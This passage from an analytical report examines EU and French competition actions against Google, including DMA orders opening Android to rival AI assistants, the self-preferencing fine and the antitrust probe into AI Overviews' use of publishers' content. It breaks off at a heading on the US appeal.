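About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android phone. They can already install ChatGPT or other assistants, but these assistants cannot do everything that Gemini does. The order covers 11 functions, which the Commission sorts into four groups.

| Group | What a rival assistant will be able to do |
|---|---|
| Being summoned | Start when the user says its wake word, even with the screen off, or holds down the home button |
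| Understanding the situation | Use the screen, microphone, camera and data that apps store on the phone, for instance to show a flight number when somebody asks for it in a message |
| Acting | Send a message or create a note in another app, order the shopping in the background, or change the phone's settings |
| Using the phone's resources | Run AI models on the phone, including Google's own small Gemini models, and keep working in the background |

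Google must provide all this free of charge, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own. It may not limit the functions to the user's default assistant, and when it adds to a function for Gemini, it must give rivals the addition at the same time. According to the European Commission, users decide what each assistant can access.

Google must have most of the functions ready with Android 18, the next major version, and no later than 1 August 2027. It has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once, so that a user could ask one for directions and another for a recipe.

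Google may limit access to five functions, including acting inside apps and reading data across them, to assistants that meet privacy and security standards. It must publish final terms and begin accepting applications by 1 May 2027, and each assessment may take no more than four weeks. The April draft had no such scheme. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that these functions are among the most important to rivals, and that standards such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" are hard for the Commission to check. Independent bodies can also certify assistants, but Google approves those bodies. The article adds that the Commission refused Apple this kind of discretion in an earlier decision about the iPhone.

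An assistant that can send messages and place orders could do serious damage if someone hijacked it, so some vetting seems justified. However, Google does the vetting and makes a competing assistant, Gemini. The four-week limit will help, but a rival whose application fails in the summer of 2027 will lose time, while Gemini will not.

Walker complained that the order would strip away safeguards such as Google's vetting of other companies' assistants. The order lets Google keep vetting them for these five functions. His complaint is stronger for the live feed from the microphone, camera and screen, which the certification scheme does not cover. There the order relies on the user's consent, on the same terms as for Google's own services.

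ITIF (2026), the think tank that had welcomed Judge Mehta's refusal to break up Google, argued that the April draft would discourage innovation across Android and regulate Google like a public utility. Bruegel (2026), a think tank in Brussels, took the opposite view, arguing that rival AI services need the same access as the gatekeeper.

### Competition in AI answers, and what publishers get

A chatbot that answers from the web has to find the right pages first. The search data order will give it Google's records of which pages people chose for questions it has rarely received, and the Android order makes it easier to reach. The two orders address two of the advantages that courts and regulators had found Google to have, its data and its hold on the devices people search from.

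The gain may still be modest. The records contain the addresses of pages but not the pages themselves, so a rival has to build or license an index. The economic study in the US case predicted only a small gain for Bing from similar data, although it did not model chatbots. Neither order restricts the AI answers on Google's own results page, so people who go to Google out of habit will see the same AI Overviews as before.

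Neither order gives publishers any rights, because both spell out existing duties that benefit other companies. Article 6(11) benefits search engines, and Article 6(7) benefits companies whose products run on or connect to Android. A specification decision cannot add a new duty, such as a duty to ask a newspaper before using its article.

If most people in Cork choose an Irish newspaper's article about the ban from their search results, the data includes that choice. A chatbot company pays Google for the cost of supplying the data, but the newspaper gets nothing. The company still has to fetch the article with its own crawler, so the newspaper keeps its existing control over access by Google's rivals but gains no new control over Google.

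The Commission expects that stronger alternatives to Google will give businesses more sources of traffic. This is plausible for search engines that show links, but less so for chatbots that answer questions directly, since readers may have no more reason to click there than under an AI Overview. The larger benefit would come later, and only if rivals took a substantial share of searches from Google. Publishers would then lose less by refusing Google's terms and have more companies to sell to.

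The Android order might create a new difficulty for publishers, because an assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps could summarise an article inside a newspaper's own app. App developers choose what to make available to assistants for some functions, but for screen automation, in which the assistant operates an app as a person would, the Commission mentions only the user's consent.

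### Google's appeals and the American reaction

Google announced on 29 September that it had appealed against both orders to the EU's General Court. It argues that the data order lacks adequate safeguards and consent, and that Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026).

An appeal does not automatically suspend an order, so Google also asked the court to put the data order on hold, as The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reported. The warning of irreversible harm matters for that request because EU judges suspend a decision only if waiting for the final ruling would cause serious and irreparable damage to the company that asks. Google has a good argument that search data cannot be taken back once it is handed over, but its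 public statements mostly concern its users' privacy. Walker's mention of trade secrets fits the test better. The court does not appear to have ruled by 5 December, weeks before the January deadline.

The US government seems not to have responded publicly to the two orders specifically. On 21 July, American lawmakers urged President Trump to investigate the DMA and the EU's Digital Services Act under Section 301, a trade law that allows retaliation against unfair foreign practices (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Trump announced an investigation of EU trade practices on 24 July (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*), but he was reacting to the fines the Commission had imposed on Google the day before.

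The US government would find it awkward to challenge the data order, because its own Justice Department had asked Judge Mehta to make Google share more search data than he eventually ordered. The Android order has no close American equivalent. Trump's investigation could still cover both orders.

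## The EU finding of July 2026 that Google favours its own services

On 23 July 2026, a week after the orders on search data and Android, the European Commission found that Google had broken the DMA by favouring its own services in search results. The finding covers shopping, travel, sports scores and a solitaire game, but not AI Overviews or AI Mode. It still matters for AI answers because the Commission had to decide when something on Google's results page counts as a separate service rather than part of search.

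### From the first redesign to the decision

The DMA's ban on self-preferencing, Article 6(5), has applied to Google Search since 7 March 2024, when Google reported its changes to comply. The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2024), the decision that opened the investigation on 25 March, lists these changes. Google had given comparison sites richer individual results and a box of their own, let comparison shopping services place product ads that led to their own websites, and added tabs that narrowed the results to comparison sites or to merchants.

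The Commission told Google on 19 March 2025 that its March 2024 measures fell short. It said Google could either remove features that went beyond what a search engine does or give similar services the same prominence. Google did neither, according to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026), which goes through the 153-page text that the Commission published in September. Google maintained in its 2025 and 2026 compliance reports that the measures were enough.

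Google changed the design of its European results in November 2024, but a coalition of more than 20 comparison sites rejected the changes a month later. In February 2026 Reuters reported that Google planned to test showing top-ranked rival search engines for hotels, flights and restaurants by default. The Commission judged the measures in force during the period it was investigating, so tests and proposals did not help Google's defence.

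Google (2025) also objected to the procedure in a submission on the DMA. It said that a company under investigation could never see all the evidence, because only its lawyers could consult the Commission's file, in a data room under restrictive conditions. The Commission replied that Google's advisers had received both non-confidential versions of every document the Commission relied on and two weeks' access to the data room.

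### When a box on the results page is a separate service

To find a breach, the Commission had to show that Google offered a service distinct from its search engine on the results page, that other companies offered similar services which also appeared there, and that Google treated its own more favourably.

The first was the most contested. EU law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. The Commission derived two ways a box of results could fall outside that definition.

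One way a box can become a separate service is through what people can do in it. Google's hotel box has a map with pins, a calendar, filters such as "top-rated", and a list of up to four offers. The Commission reasoned that Google is running a comparison service once people can filter and compare competing offers on the page with a view to buying. For searches that don't involve a purchase, the box becomes a separate service if people can use it for something unrelated to searching the internet, such as translating a phrase or playing solitaire.

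The other way is to look at where the material comes from. Google fills its sports panel mostly with data licensed from a particular group of companies, so the Commission concluded that the panel did not come from searching the web. Google's games don't come from websites either, because its own programmers write them.

On this reasoning, the Commission found that Google favoured nine of its own services: product comparison, flights, trains, lodging, local places, Google Maps, translation, sports information and games.

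Google replied that a search engine may return direct answers as well as links, and that searching "in principle, all websites" is the minimum a search engine must do, not a limit on what it may show. It also said the Commission needed evidence that people used these boxes for a purpose other than search. The Commission accepted that results can take any format, but said it should judge a box's purpose by its functions, without surveying users.

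Google may have a point that users' views matter, since the DMA's explanatory text refers to services that "certain end users" consider or use as distinct from the search engine. But "certain" suggests that a minority could be enough, so a survey might not have helped Google.

The Commission judged whether services were similar by comparing what they do, not by asking whether customers would switch between them. Ranking was the easiest part to establish, because the DMA's definition covers prominence in general as well as link order. Google's units had pictures, filters and positions at the top of the page that other companies' services did not get. Google had removed some links to its own services but kept the address and directions buttons that open Google Maps, while no competing map had an equivalent link.

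Unlike in the Shopping case, the Commission didn't have to show that any rival had lost visitors.

### The fine and the 60-day order

The Commission dated the breach from 7 March 2024, when the duty began to apply. The breach was still going on when the Commission adopted the decision about 28 months later. The Commission fined Google €460 million, about 0.13% of Alphabet's 2025 turnover. The law allowed a fine of up to 10%, or roughly €35.6 billion. The Commission set a lower fine partly because this was one of its first decisions under the DMA. It found Google at least negligent because the wording of the duty was clear and Google had suggested in June 2024 that it could remove designs thought to benefit its own services.

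The European Commission fined Google €890 million in total that day, of which €430 million was for a separate breach in the Play Store, according to its *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). Google had prevented app developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and had charged fees that were too high and lasted too long when customers bought outside the store.

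Google had 60 days from notification, until about 21 September, to end the favouring and explain how it would do so. It may choose its method, as long as it either gives similar services the same prominence or removes that prominence from its own. If Google does not comply, the Commission can impose the DMA's daily penalty payments, but only through another decision.

The Commission said in July that Google's tests for free shopping, hotel and flight results were "substantial progress towards compliance", but it was still assessing the changes to shopping ads and sports. *Google Self-Preferencing* (Januschewsky, 2026), an article by an Austrian consultant, describes a comparison by the Initiative for Neutral Search, a campaign group. The group found Google's carousel of travel ads at the top of the results for "things to do in Brussels" in August 2024, and again on 26 September 2026, five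 days after the deadline. Januschewsky argues that Google makes concessions on free features and keeps the ones that earn money. One search is weak evidence for that, although the Commission had also reported more progress on free results than on ads.

Changing the page can also hurt businesses that the DMA is supposed to help. PPC Land's *EU fines Google 890 million euros and gives it 60 days* (2026) reports that Mirai, a hotel technology company, found that hotels in regions covered by the DMA had 30% fewer clicks and 36% fewer direct bookings than hotels elsewhere. A hotel that used to get bookings through Google's box may have to pay a comparison site for them. The *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), which the European railways' association CER and other industry groups issued on the day of the decision, welcomed the finding but called "how compliance will work in practice" the central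 unresolved issue.

Google said in July that it was considering an appeal. The Commission does not appear to have announced any daily payments by 5 December.

### Why AI answers are outside the finding

AI Overviews and AI Mode are not among the nine services, and Rijo reports that neither is in the decision. The Commission mentioned them only in its press release, where it took note of Google's proposals for applying the decision's principles to both and said that dialogue would continue, but gave no timetable.

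The Commission does not appear to have explained why it left out AI Overviews, but timing was probably much of the reason. It may base a DMA decision only on objections that the company has had a chance to answer. It sent Google its objections in March 2025, about a week before AI Overviews reached nine European countries. Including AI Overviews would have meant sending new objections and delaying a decision that eighteen industry and consumer groups were already demanding in March 2026.

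The competition lawyer Thomas Höppner, who has represented publishers against Google, argued in March 2025 that the objections already covered AI Overviews. The Commission had objected to Google showing sports and financial results directly on its page unless providers of similar content had an equivalent chance to appear as prominently. An AI Overview also displays content directly, on almost any subject, and usually above everyone else's content. It arguably resembles the games too, because Google's model writes the text and no website contains it.

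The opposing argument is that AI summaries are part of a search engine as the law defines it. When somebody asks when the hosepipe ban starts, Google searches its index of the web and returns a summary that gives the date and links to its sources. The law allows results in any format, so the summary looks like a longer snippet. Google told the CMA that its AI features were deeply embedded in Search, and the CMA treated them as part of Search when it designated Google. Rijo reports that a Frankfurt court, which dismissed a surgeon's claim over an AI Overview, also took a narrow view of what counts as a separate product under Article 6(5). The court acknowledged that it was unsettled whether such summaries fall within the definition of a search engine.

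The answer may depend on what the AI is doing. The table applies the Commission's test to its own sports example and to two AI answers.

| The test | Sports panel (the Commission's finding) | AI Overview on a hosepipe ban | AI Mode comparing hotels in Cork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it distinct from search? | Yes, because Google fills it mostly with licensed data | Doubtful, because Google writes it from pages found in its index | Probably, if people can filter and compare offers there |
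| Do similar services appear in the results? | Yes, such as the sports sites Kicker and L'Équipe | Disputed, because a newspaper article gives the same fact but doesn't answer questions on any subject | Yes, hotel comparison sites |
| Does Google favour its own? | Yes | Yes, if the summary is at the top | Yes, if the comparison sites get only ordinary links |

The case is therefore strongest where an AI answer does the same job as a service that the Commission has already found to be separate. Google could not escape the order by moving its hotel box into AI Mode, because the order also forbids conduct with an equivalent effect. Google's proposals to the Commission may mainly concern how its shopping and travel services appear inside AI answers. The Commission would have to extend its reasoning considerably further to cover an AI summary of the news.

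Even if it did so, newspapers might not get what they want. Google could comply by giving other companies' AI summaries the same prominence as its own, and a newspaper would then have two summaries above its link. Google could instead make its summaries less prominent. That might bring back some clicks, since Agarwal and Sen found that almost all the lost clicks came from searches with the summary at the top. But Article 6(5) is about ranking, so it would not let a newspaper stop Google from using its article in the summary.

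### The spam policy and publishers' commercial pages

The Commission has had more effect on how Google ranks publishers' ordinary pages. A trusted website's pages tend to rank well, so a voucher company may pay a newspaper to host its discount codes on the newspaper's website. Google calls this "site reputation abuse" when the aim is to exploit the host's ranking. ITIF's *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026) gives the example of a reputable medical website that hosts a poor-quality page promoting online casinos.

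Google introduced a policy against the practice in March 2024 and widened it that November. Its staff review a site and can impose a "manual action", which pushes the offending section down in the results. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) says that removing the pages from search with a noindex tag does not lift the penalty automatically, because site owners must still reply to Google and explain. It adds that moving the pages elsewhere on the same site does not solve the problem and may lead to wider penalties.

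Publishers say the policy harms ordinary business. Sponsored sections and product reviews that earn a commission help pay for many news sites. When Google started enforcing the policy in Germany in January 2025, the news sites that had filled the top results for a Zalando discount code disappeared from those results, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025). The German media company ActMeraki complained to the Commission in April that the policy was affecting its revenue. Nobody appears to have published a figure for publishers' total losses.

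The Commission opened a DMA investigation on 13 November 2025, after its monitoring indicated that Google was demoting news sites that carried commercial partners' content. The Commission relied on Google's duty to give businesses fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to Google Search. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) quotes the Commission's concern that the policy affected "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites". Google called the accusations "without merit". Berry's *EU launches Google probe over news site suppression claim* (2025) quotes Google's chief search scientist, Pandu Nayak, as saying that the investigation "risks rewarding bad actors and degrading the quality of search results".

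Both sides have a case. Hosting a casino page on a hospital's website doesn't make the page more useful, and the owner of a small voucher site may fairly object to competing with a newspaper's reputation. But a newspaper may have checked its partner's product reviews carefully, and the partner's involvement doesn't make them spam.

On 30 August 2026, Google stopped using manual actions under its site reputation policy to lower a site's pages for people searching in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. It may instead separate the affected section from the rest of the site, so that over time the section ranks on its own merits. Eligible sites can also ask for mediation if Google rejects a request to reconsider, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*.

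This may help publishers less than it seems to. If a newspaper's voucher section ranks third only because of the newspaper's reputation, losing that advantage could lower it as much as a penalty would have. Partner content good enough to attract links and readers on its own has a better chance of ranking well.

Google has kept its site reputation policy but changed how it enforces it in Europe. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier nevertheless welcomed "the repeal of this policy", according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). Google still objects to the Commission's approach. Its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) warned that an "overbroad application of the DMA" could stop the company from dealing with real threats to its results.

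Regnier said the Commission would monitor the new approach. Its 12-month target for finishing the investigation passed in November, and it does not appear to have closed the case or found a breach. If separated sections fall as far as penalised ones did, publishers will have grounds to complain again.

The old penalties still apply outside the EEA, including in the UK. A British newspaper's voucher page can therefore rank well in Dublin but disappear from search results in London. From 17 December, the publisher's main protection in the UK will be the right to reconsideration under the CMA's fair ranking rule.

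## The EU antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content

The European Commission has one case directly about Google's AI answers. It opened the case on 9 December 2025 under Article 102, the EU's ban on abusing a dominant position. A year later it had neither charged Google nor cleared it.

### What publishers complained about

Three groups had complained to the Commission on 30 June 2025: the Independent Publishers Alliance, Movement for an Open Web, and Foxglove, a British non-profit that campaigns for fairness in the technology industry. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google's AI Overviews hit by EU antitrust complaint from independent publishers* (2025), they accused Google of misusing web content for AI Overviews and of putting its summaries above the pages they came from. They wanted an opt-out and asked for interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply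 during an investigation. They filed similar requests with the CMA.

Foxglove's (2026) copy of the complaint also has sections on copyright, media plurality and the US remedies hearing. Google replied that it sends billions of clicks to websites each day and that many claims about lost traffic are based on "highly incomplete and skewed data".

The European Commission suspects that Google uses publishers' pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them appropriately, and that publishers cannot refuse without losing access to Google Search (press release, *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, 2025).

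The investigation also covers YouTube, which Google owns. Anyone who uploads a video has to let Google use it for several purposes, including training AI models. Google shares advertising revenue with many channels, but it does not pay creators for using their videos to train AI.

The Commission's remaining concern is that these terms put other AI developers at a disadvantage, because YouTube's rules forbid them to train on its videos while Google does so itself. Since December 2024, creators have been able to authorise named companies to train on their videos, which weakens the point a little, but the permission is off by default.

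Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, said Google "may have imposed unfair terms and conditions on publishers and content creators", DW reported. Crofts and Hirst (2025), in *Google’s AI Overviews targeted in new EU antitrust probe*, counted this as Google's fifth EU antitrust investigation.

The Commission could have used the DMA, which does not require it to define a market or prove effects. Macfarlanes' *AI tools under the antitrust spotlight* suggests that the Commission probably chose Article 102 because some of the conduct did not fit the DMA's list of duties. None of those duties clearly requires a gatekeeper to pay publishers for their pages or let them refuse one particular use of those pages.

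In February 2026 the European Publishers Council added a complaint that also objected to the use of articles for training. Its executive summary, *The AI Complaint*, cites evidence that fewer than 5% of queries in interfaces such as AI Mode lead to a click on a website. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people sent to AI Mode made 0.36 outside clicks per search. The two figures are hard to reconcile, even allowing for the weaknesses of that part of the experiment.

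### Is Google dominant over publishers?

The Commission first has to show that Google has held a dominant position since AI answers appeared, so citing its 2017 Shopping decision is not enough.

Google's dominance should be the easiest part of the case to prove. Google has held more than 90% of general search in most European countries for years, and EU courts normally treat a lasting share above 50% as strong evidence of dominance. Google told the press in December 2025 that the market was "more competitive than ever" (Tobitt, 2025, *Europe to investigate Google over use of publisher content for AI*). Chatbots have grown quickly, but the CMA found in 2025 that they still handled few real searches.

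Even much wider use of ChatGPT might not help Google in this investigation, because publishers depend on Google for readers, and a chatbot that sends few readers to other sites is not an alternative. The CMA estimated that Google supplied 37% of 13 news publishers' online referrals, though that figure is disputed.

### Can a price of zero be unfair?

One example of abuse listed in Article 102 is imposing "unfair purchase or selling prices or other unfair trading conditions". Lawyers call this exploitation, because the dominant firm harms the people it deals with directly. Most big cases, including Shopping and Android, have been about exclusion, in which the firm harms its competitors.

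The usual test for an unfair price, from a 1978 Court of Justice judgment on banana prices, is whether the price bears a reasonable relation to the product's economic value. Authorities have mostly used it against sellers who charge too much. Publishers are accusing a buyer of paying too little, which courts have seldom had to consider. In 1985 film producers argued that French television companies paid too little to show their films. The Court upheld the Commission's rejection of the complaint because films varied so much in value that the producers' general evidence did not prove an abuse. Google can make the same argument about web pages, since a six-month investigation and a recipe differ in value.

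Google can also deny that the price is zero, because it sends publishers visitors in return. Publishers accepted that exchange for two decades, so the Commission would have to show that it has become unfair. In the earlier example, the ten sites supplied their pages for one more use but got 40% fewer clicks.

A presentation published by Copenhagen Business School (2025) concludes that news publishers' old bargain with Google no longer holds, because their advertising revenue has declined steadily while Google's has grown. These revenue trends are weak evidence about the effect of AI answers, since newspapers were losing advertising long before 2024. The experiments on clicks are better evidence, but Agarwal and Sen studied Americans, and the Commission would have to establish the effect in Europe.

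A comparison with what other companies pay would be more direct. The European Publishers Council says other AI providers have signed licences with publishers while Google has largely avoided doing so. But OpenAI sends publishers far fewer visitors than Google does, so it has less to offer them besides money. The price it pays therefore indicates what articles are worth to an AI company, but not necessarily what Google owes once the value of the visitors it sends is counted.

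### The other route: unfair conditions

The Commission could avoid calculating a price by challenging the condition that publishers must accept both uses or neither. In a 1974 case about the Belgian copyright society SABAM, the Court of Justice held that a dominant society could abuse its position by imposing obligations on its members that it did not need for its purpose and that unfairly limited their freedom over their own works.

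For the hosepipe article, the test is whether Google needs to be able to summarise the article to list it. Google ran a search engine for a quarter of a century without summarising articles, and it now offers a control that lets a site be listed without being summarised. Google's best reply is that AI is now part of how Search works, and that the models that write answers also help interpret queries and rank links. This is a better defence of fine-tuning than of grounding, because Google can switch off grounding for one site without affecting the rest of Search.

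The two routes lead to different remedies. If the abuse is that publishers cannot refuse to let Google use their content, an opt-out could end it, and the Commission would have no obvious basis for ordering Google to pay them. An opt-out may not be enough if the abuse is that publishers get too little in return.

The nearest precedent is from France. Hausfeld's *Innovative regulatory tools against the GAFAs* describes how, in 2019, Google made French press publishers choose between letting it display their content for free and not having it displayed. In April 2020, France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, decided that this might be an unfair trading condition. According to Le Grand Network (2020), a blog that quotes the ruling, the authority also thought that paying every publisher nothing, without examining their content, might be discriminatory.

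In France, publishers' formal right to refuse did not stop the competition authority from ruling against Google. But that ruling imposed emergency measures, for which the authority only had to show that abuse was likely, and the case ended in 2022 with commitments from Google instead of a finding of abuse. French law had also made payment the norm, so the authority could treat paying nothing as a way around the law. The Commission would have to show that paying nothing is also unfair to shops and hobby sites, which have no such right to payment.

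The European Publishers Council tries to fill part of this gap by arguing that Google systematically breaches copyright law, and that these breaches are a sign of abuse. In a 2023 case against Meta, the Court of Justice allowed a competition authority to treat a breach of data protection law similarly. But the Commission would first have to find that Google had breached copyright law. France's Autorité de la concurrence said in *Droits voisins* (2024) that nobody had yet settled whether the press right covers the use of articles in AI services.

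### The harm to other AI developers

For the part of the case about rival developers, the Commission has to prove that Google's conduct was exclusionary. Slaughter and May, a law firm, reads the recent judgments as requiring that a company used methods that depart from normal competition and that its conduct was capable of restricting competition. The Commission does not have to show that a rival has already failed.

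Its theory would be roughly that a publisher can refuse OpenAI's crawler without losing much, so OpenAI may have to pay for an article that Google gets in return for a place in its search results. Google's models then have more material, more cheaply. The European Publishers Council adds that free access for Google holds back the licensing market, since other companies have less reason to pay for what their largest competitor gets for free. Todd Davies (2026) warns in *Innovation or Infringement* that authorities should watch for firms that use generative AI to secure an early lead in markets where dominance is hard to contest.

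Google can respond that its rivals have done well anyway, citing ChatGPT's rapid growth. That growth does not disprove the theory, because the rivals might otherwise have done even better, but it would lead judges to want firmer evidence than a plausible argument.

Google could defend its conduct on YouTube by citing the Bronner judgment and arguing that the Commission is really asking it to share its own facility with competitors. It would then say the videos are not indispensable, since several companies have trained good models without permission to use them. In 2025 the Court of Justice narrowed that defence in a case about Android Auto, Google's software for cars, which Google had built for other companies' apps to use. YouTube may not be comparable, since Google opened it to people who upload videos, not to companies that want to collect them.

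The remedy for creators could also conflict with the remedy for rivals. Giving rivals the same access as Google would spread creators' videos among more AI companies, which many creators would oppose. Letting creators refuse Google and license their videos to whomever they choose would address both concerns, but it would not guarantee rivals a supply of videos.

### What Google could offer as justification

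A dominant firm can escape liability by showing that its conduct was objectively necessary, or that it brought benefits that outweighed the harm and reached consumers. Google bears the burden of proving this. It has publicly argued that "Europeans deserve to benefit from the latest technologies". Business Recorder's *Google hit by European publishers’ complaint to EU over AI Overviews* reports that Google dismissed the European Publishers Council's allegations as "inaccurate claims".

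Google has to justify the terms on which it uses publishers' content. Even if AI Overviews save people time, that doesn't show that Google had to deny publishers a choice. Google could argue that too many refusals would make the answers worse, but the CMA thought it could usually find a substitute for a missing page.

Google could more reasonably say that it needed time to build a control, which it announced and began testing on the same day in June 2026. This might excuse some of the delay, but AI Overviews had reached nine European countries in March 2025, and Google chose to launch them before the control was ready.

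### Does the opt-out end the alleged abuse?

In July 2026, the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's opt-out, with replies due on 28 August. According to Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026), the Commission asked whether they would use the opt-out and what would influence their decision. It also asked what they thought of Google's May 2026 redesign, which combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one AI search. Google declined to comment and referred to its June announcement.

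Stanciuc points out in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (2026) that the question about the redesign matters because a publisher that opts out may disappear from the part of the page people see first.

In their replies, publishers may say they won't opt out either because they are content or because they have no real alternative. Those hoping for a licensing order also have a reason to call the control useless. The Commission would therefore learn more from publishers' reasons than from a count of how many would opt out.

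How far the control helps Google depends on which part of the conduct the Commission objects to.

| Objection | What the opt-out changes |
|---|---|
| Publishers could not refuse AI answers without leaving Search | It gives them a way to refuse from the date they received the control |
| Google does not pay publishers appropriately | Nothing directly; it gives more bargaining power only to publishers that can credibly leave |
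| Google trains models on articles (raised by the European Publishers Council) | Nothing; a site has to use Google-Extended separately |
| YouTube creators have to allow AI training | Nothing |
| Rival developers have worse access to content | Little, unless many sites leave |

Even where the opt-out answers an objection, the Commission may still fine a company for an abuse that has ended. To calculate the basic fine, it multiplies a share of the relevant yearly sales by the number of years the abuse lasted. If that share were a hypothetical €100 million, an abuse that ran from March 2025 to September 2026 would produce a basic fine of about €150 million, and one that lasted four years would produce €400 million. The Commission can then increase or reduce the basic amount.

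Publishers have good arguments that the abuse is continuing. In the ten-site example, a site that left on its own lost clicks and gained nothing. A right to leave does not make the terms much fairer if using it would do every publisher too much harm. Google can answer that the lost clicks come from competition with a new product, not from any condition it imposes, and that the law does not guarantee anyone visitors. This answer seems right for a publisher whose facts are available elsewhere, but less convincing for one whose own reporting Google used in the summary.

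The Wolters Kluwer article is also sceptical of licence fees, because they could leave publishers dependent on Google for funding and would not bring readers back. It argues that authorities should instead ask whether Google competes on its merits when it places a summary above the sites that supplied the material. A remedy based on this approach would address where Google puts the summary, which an opt-out does not change.

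### The French complaints

Once the Commission opens a case, national authorities lose the power to apply EU competition rules to the same practices. French daily newspapers have nevertheless gone back to the French competition authority, relying on commitments Google made to it in 2022. Those commitments oblige Google to negotiate payments to the press in good faith, openly and without discrimination. They run until 2027, and the authority can renew them once for another five years.

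Google launched AI Overviews and AI Mode in France on 22 July 2026. On 11 August the Alliance de la presse d'information générale (APIG), which represents nearly 300 newspapers, asked the authority to enforce the commitments. APIG said Google had launched the services before starting proper negotiations, in a statement that the picture agencies' association CEPIC republished as *Google's AI services* (2026). Publishers could accept an update to their existing licence or withdraw their pages and lose visibility.

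*Google AI summaries* (Duchêne, 2026) reports that Google told the French media that sites could choose whether to appear in the AI features, and that it had revised its press payments to take account of them. If so, Google accepts that its payments should reflect the display of protected articles in AI answers, and the French dispute is partly about how much it should pay and who decides.

The dailies also cited an estimate by Arcom, France's media regulator, from European countries that already had AI summaries. Duchêne reports that the summaries reduced traffic by 33% to 38%. In the English version of the alliance's statement, they account for 33% to 38% of the traffic lost, which would be a much smaller effect. The French authority would need to see how Arcom reached its figure before relying on it.

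The dailies want a decision like the one the authority made on 8 July against Meta, the owner of Facebook. Meta's payment agreements with French publishers had expired by early 2025, and talks on new ones had failed. According to Autorité de la concurrence's *Related rights* (2026), Meta had probably abused a dominant position by trying to impose its own method of calculating payment and by withholding the information publishers needed to judge its offers. The authority ordered Meta to supply that information within 15 days, negotiate in good faith, and leave the display of the publishers' content unchanged during the talks. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the order in the dailies' case on 29 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition authority investigation into Meta over alleged abuse of dominant position* (2026).

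The ruling helps the dailies because it treats a payment formula imposed by one side as a possible abuse, even if the formula yields some payment. It also helps them by showing that an authority can act over missing information without first deciding the right price. At the press conference on the ruling, the authority's president, Benoît Cœuré, said that Google had to pay for protected content in AI Overviews under the press right. The authority had left that question open in 2024, and his remark does not settle it.

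Meta had paid nothing since its agreements ran out, which made the harm urgent and easy to show. Google, by contrast, has licences in place and says it has adjusted them. The dailies may therefore find it easier to prove that Google broke its 2022 commitments than to prove that they need emergency protection.

Five other French organisations complained jointly to the Commission instead, about AI Overviews and AI Mode. They represent magazines, trade titles, independent news sites, online services and digital marketing firms. They announced the complaint in a statement dated 29 October, which one of them published the next day. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, reports that the evidence consists of material collected from French publishers and an analysis of Google's practices since the launch. The groups have not published either,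 and their statement gives no traffic figures.

In July, three of the five groups had said in GESTE's *Google AI Overviews AI Mode* (2026) that they would measure the effects of the launch. France suits such a study because it got the summaries more than a year after neighbouring countries, so researchers could compare French sites with sites where nothing changed that summer. But the groups had only 14 weeks of data, including the August holidays, when they announced the complaint.

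The French evidence could also help show whether the opt-out is enough. In Germany, AI Overviews ran for more than a year before publishers could refuse them. In France, they arrived after Google had announced the opt-out, and by August Google said French sites could use it. If French publishers lost readers but still did not opt out, the Commission would have evidence about whether the opt-out gives them effective control, which the five groups say publishers lack.

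### How the case could end

The Commission could charge Google by sending it a statement of objections. Google could then read the Commission's file, reply in writing and ask for a hearing. If the Commission still found an abuse, it could fine Google and order it to stop. National courts would have to accept that finding, which would make it much easier for publishers to sue for damages.

Google could instead offer commitments, and the Commission could make them binding without deciding whether Google had broken the law. The opt-out is an obvious starting point, perhaps with deadlines, clearer data and an independent monitor. This would be quicker than an infringement decision, and Google would avoid a fine. Publishers would get enforceable rules but no infringement finding to use in a damages claim. They would get payment only if the Commission insisted that Google negotiate, as France did.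 Compliance would also need monitoring, since Google broke some of the commitments it made in France.

The Commission could also close the case, for example if it concluded that the opt-out had met its concerns. The publishers who complained would be entitled to a decision explaining why their complaint was rejected, which they could challenge in the EU courts. National authorities would regain the power to examine the same conduct, so the French or German authorities might open new cases.

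Reuters reported in September that publishers' answers to the questionnaire could determine the outcome. The Commission appears to have taken no public step in the case since. It has promised to prioritise the investigation, but antitrust cases have no legal deadline. The Android case took three years and three months from formal opening to decision, and the Shopping case took six years and seven months. At those speeds, the Commission would decide this case between March 2029 and July 2032.

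The Commission could act sooner by imposing the interim measures that publishers requested in 2025 and again when the case opened. To do so, it would need to find a probable abuse and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. Harm to publishers alone might not meet that test, and urgency has become harder to prove now that Google can point to an opt-out.

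## The US appeal and publishers' own lawsuits

In the US, publishers who object to AI answers have sued Google. They rely heavily on Judge Mehta's 2024 ruling that Google illegally maintained its search monopoly. Google has asked the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to overturn that ruling. The Justice Department and the states have also appealed, because Mehta let Google keep paying to be the default search engine.

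### What the appeals court has to decide

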